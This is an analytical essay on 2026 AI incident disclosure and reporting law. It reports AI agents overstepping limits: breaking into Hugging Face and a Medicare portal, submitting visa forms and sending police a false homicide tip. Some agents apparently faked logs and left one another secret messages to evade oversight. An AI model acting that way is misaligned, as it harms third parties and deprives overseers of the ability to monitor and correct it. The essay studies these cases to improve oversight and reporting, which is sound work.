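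The agency's staff then took until 15 September to confirm the flaw. The prime minister's office and the country's cybersecurity coordinators heard about it nine days after the email arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the matter public at the United Nations on 23 September. Government staff had worried that OpenAI might announce it before they were ready.

OpenAI was therefore not responsible for all of the delay, but it chose how to deliver the message. It emailed the government's public inbox, where staff would reasonably queue a vulnerability report with the others. It should have telephoned, because its own model had already exploited the flaw to break in. OpenAI seems instead to have used the procedure for a flaw that a researcher had only noticed.

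OpenAI apologised on 29 September. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reported that the company called the event "a new kind of cyber incident" and said the internal model had lacked the safeguards on its public products. Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by the delay, but also called the company very constructive and open once the matter was public.

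A week later Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised in person at a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. He said the company now knew that it was "better to inform, even with partial information" (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). This implies that OpenAI had waited until it understood the event better. The delay was poorly justified, even though a premature warning can be wrong and alarm people for nothing, because the agency could have started closing the hole while OpenAI continued its analysis. Kwon promised immediate notification in future and a review of agents' activity back to November 2025, and said that OpenAI would support laws making such reports compulsory.

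Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the same inquiry that his company had found no unauthorised access to Australian government websites, and that it would have notified the government "within a matter of days or sooner" if it had. Three days later, Anthropic published a report about its models' behaviour on American government websites.

### Visa applications and a murder tip

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) reported that Claude had, among other things, submitted sensitive forms on real websites and worked around restrictions to reach data. The company judged the practical effects minimal and the behaviour much less serious than the earlier intrusions. It had notified every government agency involved and briefed the White House.

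EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude had sent 20 visa applications through a State Department website, one in May and 19 in August. Officials had not processed any of them when the problem became known. On 18 July, a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) explains that Anthropic had set the model to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. The police page asked the public for information about killings, so submitting a tip was the obvious task to invent.

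Anthropic took more than two months to discover that its AI had sent Philadelphia police a false homicide tip, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*. The tip had been marked as spam and seems to have wasted no detectives' time, but the police were still angry. They said that such cases "involve real victims, grieving families", and called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable.

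Anthropic judged the form by the damage it did, which was almost none because nobody acted on it. The police were thinking about what a false lead could do to a murder inquiry or a family, and about how long they would have had to rely on it. Under aviation's approach, the event would be reported, as the police would want, since an event that did no harm this time may do some the next. Its severity would still be rated low, in line with Anthropic's judgment.

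The report also prompted the White House to impose a reporting mandate, as Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) wrote the same day in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*.

### How long disclosure took

The following table sets out when each event happened and when people learned of it. All dates are in 2026.

| Event | Happened | Developer found it | Affected party told | Public told | Who revealed it first |
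|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19 July | 20 July | 16 July by the victim, 21 July by OpenAI | Hugging Face, without knowing whose models were involved |
| OpenAI: Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 23 September | Australia's prime minister |
| Anthropic: three intrusions | April onwards | 24 July | From 27 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Anthropic: fourth intrusion | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September | Anthropic |
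| Anthropic: visa applications | One in May, 19 in August | By 9 October | By 9 October | 9 October | Anthropic, without naming the agency |
| Anthropic: false murder tip | 18 July | After mid-September | By 9 October | 9 October | Anthropic, without naming the police, who identified themselves the same day |

The disclosure lags follow from these dates. Where a company has given only a month, the lag is a range.

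| Event | From the event to finding it | From finding it to telling the affected party | From the event to telling the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 8 days | 1 day | 5 days (Hugging Face), 10 days (OpenAI) |
| Medicare portal | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days | About 14 weeks |
| Three intrusions | About 3 to 4 months for the oldest | 3 days | About 3 to 4 months for the oldest |
| Fourth intrusion | 6 to 8 months | Under 6 weeks | 7 to 8 months |
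| Visa applications | Unknown | Unknown | 4 to 5 months for the first, 6 to 10 weeks for the rest |
| False murder tip | Over 2 months | Under about 3 weeks | 83 days |

It usually took longer to notice a failure than to tell people about it. Anthropic took three days to notify its first victims, but about three months or more to discover the oldest case. Its promise to the Australian inquiry is less reassuring than it sounds, because a company can honestly promise to notify people within days of finding a problem and still leave them exposed for half a year. Better monitoring would have shortened most of these delays more than pressure to be candid would have.

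Disclosure was also slow in the Medicare case. OpenAI knew about the break-in for at least four weeks before it emailed the agency. The 72-hour limit for European aviation staff is not directly comparable because it applies to reports within their own organisation, but four weeks would be hard to excuse under any such rule.

The Hugging Face figures understate OpenAI's delay because they start from the alarm that it acted on. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about its models 23 days after 27 June, when responders understood that a test was misusing the internal system. That was about eight weeks after a team first saw forbidden internet access in late May. The break-in had not yet happened for most of those eight weeks, but OpenAI might have prevented it by treating the May sighting as reportable.

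These lags are all for events that somebody eventually disclosed. Events that a developer found and kept to itself, or that remain unnoticed in the logs, have no lag to measure, so the table probably makes the industry look quicker than it is.

### Names and details

Anthropic's October report does not name the organisations involved and limits the detail about each case, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. OpenAI similarly calls one of the companies its agents affected "Organization 1".

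NASA removes the identity of whoever made the mistake, but may leave in the location if others need it to avoid the hazard. AI developers do the opposite, naming themselves and withholding where the failure happened. Naming themselves makes developers more accountable, and it means that each report does them some harm. Withholding the victim's name is reasonable while a vulnerability remains unfixed, but it also stops outsiders from checking whether the effects were as small as the developer says. In Philadelphia, the public learned the police's view of the incident only because the police chose to identify themselves as the affected organisation.

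The reports also share a weakness with any account a company writes about itself, because the developer decides which events to include, how serious they were and when the investigation is finished. Anthropic's first count of its intrusions was wrong, and its first explanation was incomplete. OpenAI's first notice left out most of the warning signs. Both companies later corrected the record, to their credit, but either company's first account would have misled readers in the company's favour.

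### Microsoft AI

Suleyman asked companies to respond to any risk or failure by first telling the wider world about it. The closest examples have come from his competitors OpenAI and Anthropic, which have published reports about unplanned events involving their own models. Microsoft AI, which he has run since 2024, is not publicly known to have published a similar report.

The reason may be innocent. Microsoft AI may run fewer tests of the kind that went wrong, or it may have searched its records and found nothing. It may also not have looked. In July, Anthropic publicly encouraged other developers to carry out reviews like its own. A developer that did so and found nothing could report that in a paragraph and say how many records it had searched. Orr gave the Australian inquiry a short answer of this kind about government websites. Without such an answer from Microsoft, nobody outside the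 company can tell whether it found nothing or never searched.

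## Reporting to governments

Google's Gemini model hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. No US federal law clearly required Google to report the break-ins.

California and the European Union require developers of the most powerful models to report certain failures, and New York and Illinois will do so from the start of 2027. But legislators wrote these laws mostly with catastrophes in mind. The failures that developers disclosed in 2026 were much smaller, and few clearly had to be reported to anyone.

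### California's critical safety incidents

California's *SB 53* (2025) applies to developers who have trained, or begun to train, an AI model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report any critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Only the attorney general can seek fines, and only from developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

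Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, or alters or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The act reserves this term for risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must have helped someone with a weapon of mass destruction, escaped control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.
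- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

The first three categories apply only when someone has been harmed, so a near miss can qualify only under the fourth. That category is also narrow because it requires deception, which excludes a model that reaches the internet through a badly configured filter without hiding anything.

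If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. This shorter deadline covers only events that already belong to one of the four categories, so in most cases somebody must already have been hurt before it can apply.

The act requires the reporting form to have fields for the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. It doesn't require fields for what caused the failure or how another developer could avoid it. A pilot's report to NASA is usually more informative because the pilot explains what went wrong and often suggests a remedy.

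Large developers must also send the state summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. These risks include models getting round oversight, so a company could mention an escape from a test environment, but it doesn't have to list individual events.

### California's view of the Hugging Face attack

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report. When the San Francisco news site Mission Local later asked the office about this, a spokesperson said that the act "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

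The first three categories clearly don't apply, because nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. It is less clear whether the fourth applies. Snow spoke 16 days before OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports, which contained much new evidence about deception. According to Mission Local, the investigators found that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs.

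The act's exception for tests may not apply. The agents were taking a test at the time, but OpenAI had designed it to measure their ability to hack, not to find out whether they would deceive OpenAI. It is also unclear whether the deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI could say that its agents were trying to steal the answers to a test, which is far less serious than killing 50 people. A critic could answer that about 700 agents attacked another company with no human directing them, and that an unsupervised cyberattack is one of the dangers the act names. The state's reading is defensible, but the act's wording doesn't establish that it is correct.

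It is also unclear how well developers are complying with the rest of the act. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the attack.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. That bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to report within 72 hours any event that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including a model autonomously doing something its user had not requested. Because it covered increased risk as well as actual harm, it was much closer to a near-miss rule than SB 53, the law that replaced it.

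In August, OpenAI too called for a stronger law, saying that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards", according to Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The company had opposed the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

### New York and Illinois

Fischer and Presta explain that New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 set a shorter deadline of 72 hours but use essentially the same definition of a reportable incident as California. They add that no AI breakout so far has clearly met that definition. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

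The shorter deadline will make little difference while so few events qualify. It also starts only when the developer learns of the incident, so it would not have helped Anthropic discover its oldest intrusion sooner, which took months. It could have helped in the Medicare case, where OpenAI waited weeks to write after learning of the break-in, but only if the law had covered the event.

Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that the RAISE Act also requires reports from too few sources. It covers developers based on how much money and computing power they use for training, but the danger from an agent depends more on how independently it works and what tools it can use. A developer that releases a model for anyone to download may also never see what goes wrong afterwards. They therefore propose collecting reports from all the companies that build, adapt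 and use AI, much as Shrishak proposed in 2023.

They also warn that the act gives some of these companies a reason to avoid reporting. It created a state office, called DIGIT, to monitor incidents and enforce the law, so a developer reports its failures to the body that may penalise it. Matias and Zhang suggest making reports easier to file and setting strict standards for conflicts of interest. Easier filing would help a small company that lacks the staff to write a report, but it would do less for a large company that worries mainly about what the state will do with the report.

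*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that California's choices matter beyond its borders. For example, two other large states have already adopted nearly the same definition as California.

### The EU's serious incidents

Article 3(49) of the EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious damage to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The EU covers far more than California does, because one death is enough and the model need not have acted alone, but both require that harm has happened.

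The EU's AI Act requires two groups of companies to report serious incidents. Under Article 55, providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, must tell the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, "without undue delay". The code of practice for these models sets deadlines for the companies that have signed it, which include OpenAI and Anthropic. They have two days to report disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. They must then send updates at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

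Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applications or form part of a medical device, to report serious incidents to a national authority within 15 days. The limit is ten days if someone dies and two days for the most serious disruptions. An employer or hospital that uses such a system and notices a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, and then the authorities. This would cover some of the deployers that California's law leaves out.

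But the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that the EU already regulates. Article 73 has little practical effect until those rules apply.

The duty on general-purpose models is already in force, and the Commission has been able to fine their providers since August 2026. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company the size of Google, that could be billions of euros, while California's maximum is $1 million.

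### The AI Office investigates OpenAI

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office. The office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, as Fischer and Presta report.

It isn't clear that OpenAI had to report the attack. The attack killed nobody, disrupted no critical infrastructure and is not known to have seriously damaged property or violated anyone's fundamental rights. But the Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, and the code of practice sets a deadline for reporting them. The guidelines aren't binding, and companies follow the code voluntarily.

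OpenAI could also object that Article 2(8) of the act exempts research, testing and development of a model before it reaches the market. OpenAI has said that at least one of the models involved was a research prototype it would never have released. If the exemption covers a test that spills over into another company's systems, much of what went wrong in 2026 falls outside the act, because it happened during testing or internal use. The text allows this argument, though the result would be odd for a law concerned with the most powerful models.

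Other developers will be watching the outcome, because OpenAI may have reported an event it could have kept from the AI Office, and it now faces an investigation. A cautious lawyer might advise the next company to say nothing until it is certain the definition applies. The office still has a good reason to act, because accepting a notice with little detail would encourage other companies to submit similar ones. To reduce the risk that companies stay silent, the office could make clear that it is investigating what OpenAI left out, and that it welcomes early reports even when they are incomplete.

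### Rules for companies that have been hacked

Older disclosure laws cover some AI incidents, but they mostly require the victim to disclose them. Under the rules of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a public company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days if it decides that the incident is material to investors. The company must describe the nature, scope and timing of the incident and its likely effect on the business (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*).

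The four days start when the company decides that the incident is material, and it can spend weeks deciding. The rule also covers only incidents on the company's own systems. If a developer's agent breaks into a small business, the incident is on the small business's systems, and it may be far too minor to matter to the developer's shareholders. The rule did not apply to Anthropic when it found its intrusions, because it wasn't yet a public company.

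All 50 states also require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal information. Most of the AI break-ins reported so far did not expose personal data, according to Fischer and Presta, so these laws seldom apply either.

A wider federal rule is late. Congress passed a law in 2022 that will require operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) was expected to finish the detailed rule by September 2026, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026) reported that in November the rule was still waiting for White House review, and that CISA had meanwhile expanded its existing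 reporting form. A power company attacked by an AI agent would be an obvious candidate to report under this rule, but the agent's developer probably would not be.

The main duties compare as follows:

| Rule | Who must report | What they must report | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery |
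| California SB 53, imminent danger | The same | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Police or another suitable authority | 24 hours from discovery |
| New York and Illinois, from 2027 | Developers of frontier models | Essentially the same incidents as in California | The state | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incident | EU AI Office | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice |
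| EU AI Act, Article 73, in practice from December 2027 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incident | National authority | 2 to 15 days |
| SEC rule | Public companies | Material cybersecurity incident | Investors, in a public filing | 4 business days from deciding it is material |

### The federal guidance on control incidents

On 16 October 2026, a week after Anthropic disclosed what its models had done on government websites, CISA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the standards agency NIST published voluntary advice for developers. In *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, Johnson (2026) calls it the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing the environments in which companies test AI models.

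NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) lists notifying the government as one of ten practices, which range from designing technical controls to sharing information publicly. The agencies call AI "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term.

Their definitions are the most useful part for a reporting system. A *control incident* is an event in which AI agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the explicit or implicit limits their operator has set on the task, or the operator's ability to oversee them. An event can count even if it affects nobody outside the company. If an attacker tricks an agent into misbehaving, the agent's actions count as instructed, so the event is an ordinary security problem rather than a control incident.

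A *near miss* is an event that presented a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of becoming a control incident but did not become one. The agencies advise companies to set criteria and severity scores for near misses as well as for incidents. No other official document discussed here treats near misses as seriously.

The agencies also explain why cybersecurity rules are a poor substitute. A cybersecurity incident targets a computer system or its data, while a control incident is caused by an AI system. An incident can be both, as when an agent hacks a company, but an agent can also contact outsiders, move money or operate machinery without permission and without breaching any computer.

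The definition does not fix how severe an incident must be to count as "significant", and the agencies have left a common set of severity scores for future work. When it announced the guidance, the NSA (2026) described control incidents more narrowly, as significant actions with "real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. An agent that took over one of its developer's own servers might not fit that description, although it would meet the definition in the guidance.

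### The White House and Congress

After Anthropic's October report, the White House went beyond the guidance and demanded that developers disclose such events immediately. It assigned Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to set up a process for this. The demand carries political weight with companies that want government contracts, but it isn't a statute. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta wrote that no federal law clearly requires companies to report breakouts.

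The Pentagon would also be an awkward recipient of failure reports because it buys AI from some of the leading developers. A company that reports a failure there may be telling an important customer that its product is unreliable. Pilots who report to NASA do not have this problem, because NASA is not their customer.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia have also signed a White House accord that commits them to four layers of controls and audits. These should help prevent or uncover incidents, but the accord doesn't by itself require companies to report them.

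One bill in Congress would require AI companies to report dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight. Its sponsor called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill", according to Merken and Scarcella. Another proposal would impose a duty of care, under which the commerce secretary could demand evidence that companies were taking precautions. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, thinks Congress could plausibly set up an incident-reporting regime. He attributes the recent failures to faulty test environments, which he says companies could have prevented by following years-old cybersecurity standards. If he is right, reports would be especially useful, because a company's rivals could check their own test environments for the same faults.

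Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries using public information available by the end of August. Fewer than 30 per cent had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

### Four events under three definitions

The table below applies the Californian, European and federal definitions to four of the events that developers disclosed in 2026. The results under New York's and Illinois's laws would be much the same as under California's. The federal column is hypothetical because the agencies published their guidance after all four events. "Disputed" means there are published arguments or official positions on both sides, and "open" means the wording leaves room for doubt.

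| Event | Critical safety incident (California) | Serious incident (EU) | Control incident (federal guidance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | Open. The state says no, but the agents faked logs | Disputed. OpenAI reported it, but none of the listed harms is known to have occurred | Yes |
| OpenAI agent enters the Medicare statistics portal | No. No injury and no known deception of OpenAI | Open. No listed harm is known, but the Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches | Yes |
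| Claude submits 20 visa applications | No | Probably not | Probably, if 20 unprocessed forms are "significant" |
| Claude sends police a false murder tip | No | Probably not | Open. Anthropic had told the model to invent tasks and carry them out |

The false tip is the hardest to classify under the federal guidance. Anthropic never asked for a false murder tip, but it did ask the model to do whatever task it invented. Someone could therefore argue that the action was instructed and so was not a control incident. The stronger argument is probably that Anthropic had implicitly forbidden the model to deceive the police, and the guidance recognises implicit limits. But a company that preferred not to report the tip could reasonably argue otherwise.

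Claude Haiku 4.5, which sent the tip, is one of Anthropic's smaller models. If Anthropic trained it with less computing power than the threshold in California's SB 53, the act would not require the company to report any critical safety incident involving it. The act only encourages developers to report such incidents for models below the threshold.

Of the three definitions, only the federal one clearly covers any of these events, and it comes from a document that nobody has to follow. It would also have covered OpenAI's earlier warnings. In May, a team saw agents on the internet without permission, which was already a control incident under the federal definition but did not meet the Californian or European one because no one had yet been harmed.

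A lower threshold would bring in many more reports. Researchers at the leading companies told reporters that hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have occurred over the summer, according to Johnson. That would be a lot for a state emergency office but not for a dedicated system like NASA's, which handles thousands of reports every month. An AI incident would take more work to understand than a pilot's mistake, since someone may have to read thousands of pages of logs, but the number of reports alone doesn't justify a threshold of 50 deaths.

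### What governments do with the reports

The California Legislature exempted critical safety incident reports from the state's public records law, so a journalist or competitor cannot obtain them through a records request. The state's portal accepts confidential reports from the public as well as from developers, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. An engineer at another company could therefore file one, as could the owner of a website that an AI agent had attacked.

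But the reports are not confidential within government. The Office of Emergency Services or the attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor, federal agencies and other state agencies, but must first consider risks to trade secrets and security. The act does not stop the attorney general from using a report against the company that sent it. NASA's arrangement is nearly the opposite, since the agency publishes many reports and the regulator ordinarily may not use them against the sender.

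The EU likewise requires officials to keep companies' information confidential, but the AI Office both receives the reports and investigates the companies that send them. SEC filings are public from the start.

None of these regimes gives a reporting company immunity, although employees who blow the whistle have some protection in California and the EU. Under SB 53, developers can be fined for materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The act has no similar exception for honest mistakes that cause incidents.

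From 2027, California will publish a yearly report with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. This is a start, but anonymising incidents will be hard when only a handful of companies train such models. A sentence about agents breaking into a firm that hosts AI models would identify OpenAI at once. If California publishes only totals to avoid this, other developers will learn very little. The EU's AI Act has no comparable duty to publish lessons from the incidents that providers of general-purpose models report.

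Little is publicly known about how often companies file. California has not published any critical safety incident reports, and outsiders could not obtain one if it existed. The first yearly report may show that nobody has filed any. OpenAI's notice to the AI Office appears to be the only publicly known filing under either law about the four events above. Anthropic told the American agencies whose websites its models had used and briefed the White House, but no reporting law is known to have required this.

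### Fines and protected reports

Unlike no-blame reporting, a duty backed by a fine can leave a developer with a reason to keep quiet. Suppose a developer finds in its logs that one of its agents entered a stranger's database, and the owner hasn't noticed. Reporting this will certainly bring questions and perhaps an investigation, while keeping quiet risks a fine only if somebody discovers the event and shows that it met the legal definition. California's maximum fine is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company the state can fine, and a much smaller share for the largest. The EU's fines are large enough to worry any developer, but they too depend on discovery.

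Governments can encourage reporting by fining companies that fail to report or by protecting those that do. Protection matters more for events that only the company can see, because it can easily avoid a fine by staying silent. Fines suit events too large to hide, where the government mainly needs the company to report quickly and truthfully.

If a reporting deadline starts at discovery, a company that doesn't search its logs has nothing to report. Anthropic found its fourth intrusion in a second search. Under a strict reporting law with heavy fines, each such search could create new legal duties, so some companies might prefer to search less. To counter this, lawmakers could require developers to monitor their agents and keep the records. Or they could treat a company more leniently if it found the incident itself, as the FAA already does with airlines.

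Aviation uses both compulsory and protected reports. American operators must immediately notify the NTSB, which investigates accidents, of any accident and of serious incidents on a published list, such as an in-flight fire or a flight control failure. They then have ten days to send a written report on an accident. People can voluntarily report lesser events to NASA, with protection. Because NASA passes on any reports of accidents, nobody can use the voluntary system to escape the compulsory one. In Europe, a single law requires reports of less serious hazards too and protects people who make honest mistakes.

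In both places, pilots know which events they have to report, because the rules name specific things that happen to aircraft. Under SB 53, an engineer at an AI company has to decide whether a model's deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. Two honest engineers could easily disagree, and their lawyers will tend to favour the answer that requires no report. A rule that named observable events, such as an agent entering someone else's computer system without permission, would be easier to follow. It would have covered both the Hugging Face and Medicare cases, regardless of how anyone judged the risk of catastrophe.

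For AI, governments have so far adopted only the mandatory part of aviation's reporting system, and they have set a very high threshold for what must be reported. California has a portal through which a developer can voluntarily report a near miss, but the state has not promised developers anything in return.

SB 53 offers one way to lower the reporting threshold without a new statute. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that aims to reduce catastrophic risk and has reporting standards at least as strict as the state's. A developer can then choose to follow that document instead of the state's standards, but once it has opted in, failing to comply breaks state law. If the office designated a future version of the October guidance, companies that opted in would be legally bound by practices that are now voluntary. But a company would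 have little reason to choose the stricter option unless it gained something, such as protection for what it reported.

Federal agencies are still working out what they want reports for. NIST held a workshop on managing AI incidents in May 2026, with more than 400 participants, and published its findings in November. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the agency's future work includes revising its incident response guidelines, clarifying what developers and users are each responsible for, and helping organisations share information about incidents with one another.

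## Pooling reports in databases and exchanges

To turn separate reports into shared knowledge, someone has to receive them, work out which ones describe the same event, file them so that others can search them, notice when a failure recurs, and tell the people who could prevent it. NASA does all of this for pilots, while in AI different organisations each do part of it. Public catalogues draw mostly on the press, several bodies provide forms for reporting flaws, and six large companies exchange information privately. A draft published in August 2026 would create something closer to NASA's system.

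### Public catalogues

The AI Incident Database is a free online archive of alleged harms and near harms involving AI, run by the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative. Anyone can submit a report, which is usually a news article but may be a research paper or an official finding. An editor decides whether to accept each report and links accepted ones to an incident by hand (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, 2025).

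One example is a warehouse robot that punctured a can of bear repellent at an Amazon site in New Jersey. One article in the file says that 54 workers needed treatment, and another's headline says that 24 went to hospital. Both figures may be right, and a reader learns more from having both articles. But journalists can seldom find out why such an accident happened, which the operator of another warehouse would want to know.

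The database is growing quickly. Russo and colleagues worked with 815 incidents and 3,805 reports in 2025. The incident numbers had reached 1,618 by the end of July 2026 and 1,828 by mid-November.

These numbers partly reflect how much the editors search for incidents. Atherton (2026) explains in *AI Incident Roundup* that many of the 148 incidents added between May and July came from going back through older stories. At least 15 of them concern Kosovo. Atherton had noticed reports of manipulated videos around an election there, and then searched the local press for earlier cases that foreign media had missed. Ranking countries by their entries for those months would wrongly suggest that Kosovo, with fewer than two million people, was among the worst places in the world for AI incidents.

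Most entries also describe a different kind of failure from those that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026. Of the 148 entries, 27 involve scams and impersonation and 25 involve political manipulation. Only 11 fall under agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse, and several of those involve criminals using AI as a tool. Later roundups will have more, because Atherton had not yet processed some incidents from late July.

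Some incidents in the database come from sources other than journalists. As of mid-November, the newest came from the victim, the research organisation Epoch AI. While the company Trajectory Labs was testing the safety of publicly available models, its agents tried to exploit Epoch's website and impersonated staff. Epoch published its own account but did not name the models or their developers, because it had not verified which ones were involved.

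The AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) also takes submissions from the public. It covers events that could have caused harm as well as those that did. But its definition of an incident, as quoted in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), includes only an event that "becomes public". A model's escape that an engineer catches in time therefore doesn't qualify if the company keeps it quiet.

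The largest catalogue belongs to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. On 5 December 2026 its monitor listed about 19,660 incidents and hazards, more than ten times as many as the AI Incident Database. The OECD covers this many by using software to collect news articles from around the world and AI to do much of the classification.

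The method lowers the quality of the records. In one case the OECD monitor classed an account of job losses as an incident on the grounds that it clearly linked AI to the losses, even though the monitor's AI-generated note described the account as anonymous and unverified. The software can't phone anyone to check an account, as NASA's analysts can. The OECD also points out that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, which could mean that AI has become safer or that journalists are writing more about other AI topics.

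All three catalogues miss what the press misses, as Shrishak complained in 2023. Justin Philip Flores, a reader commenting on a CircleID article, describes an example. A cloud firewall caught an Alibaba agent called ROME escaping during training. The team first took this for an ordinary security incident, and traced it to their own agent only by matching the firewall's timestamps to the training records. They reported it as an anecdote in a much longer research paper, and according to Flores the media did not pick it up for months. OpenAI's warning signs in May 2026 were even less visible, because nobody outside the company could have catalogued them until it published its report in August.

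A better form could at least get more information from the people who know what happened. The OECD's common reporting framework, published in 2025, has 29 criteria. According to Sidhu and colleagues, it covers how autonomous the system was, whether several systems interacted, and whether the AI caused the harm directly or only contributed. Reporters can also choose from causes such as human error and relying too much on the system. News articles rarely include these details. The developer could provide most of them, but the framework is a common standard and doesn't require anyone to fill it in.

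### Channels for people who find flaws

Companies need reports from outsiders because their own monitoring misses many failures. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of failures in cloud services that run generative AI, in which people reported 38.3 per cent of the incidents and automated monitors caught the rest. But a researcher who finds a flaw may not know whom to tell. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) called for a central organisation to sort reports and pass them to everyone concerned.

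*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu et al., 2026) compares 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security organisations and incident databases. It also draws on consultations with 49 experts, many from organisations that receive such reports. Only three of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports. Eight have some arrangement for coordinating with other organisations, but there is little evidence that developers pass reports to competitors, even when a competitor's model probably has the same flaw. Someone who finds a way round the safeguards of five companies' models may therefore have to fill in a separate form for each company.

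One of the 12 systems belongs to MITRE, a nonprofit that also maintains the standard public list of software vulnerabilities. MITRE accepts reports of incidents involving any company's AI. Its form has 53 fields, 15 of them compulsory, while the one OpenAI uses for security flaws has seven. More detail helps the recipient judge how urgent a report is, but a long form discourages people from reporting. MITRE shares the reports with other organisations but has no way to make them public.

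MITRE doesn't accept anonymous reports. This is acceptable by aviation's standard, as long as the recipient removes the reporter's name before anyone else sees the report.

In June 2026, Longpre and colleagues published FLARE-AI, which they built to connect these systems. Its form starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the third answer is yes, the form stops and explains where to report such material, because even possessing the evidence can be a crime. Otherwise, the first two answers determine which questions follow. Only six fields are compulsory, and the longest version has 30.

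The software then produces a report in a standard machine-readable format. The sender can just download it, or choose recipients from dozens of developers, security agencies and databases and send it to them all at once. If the report names a particular model, FLARE-AI suggests who should receive it.

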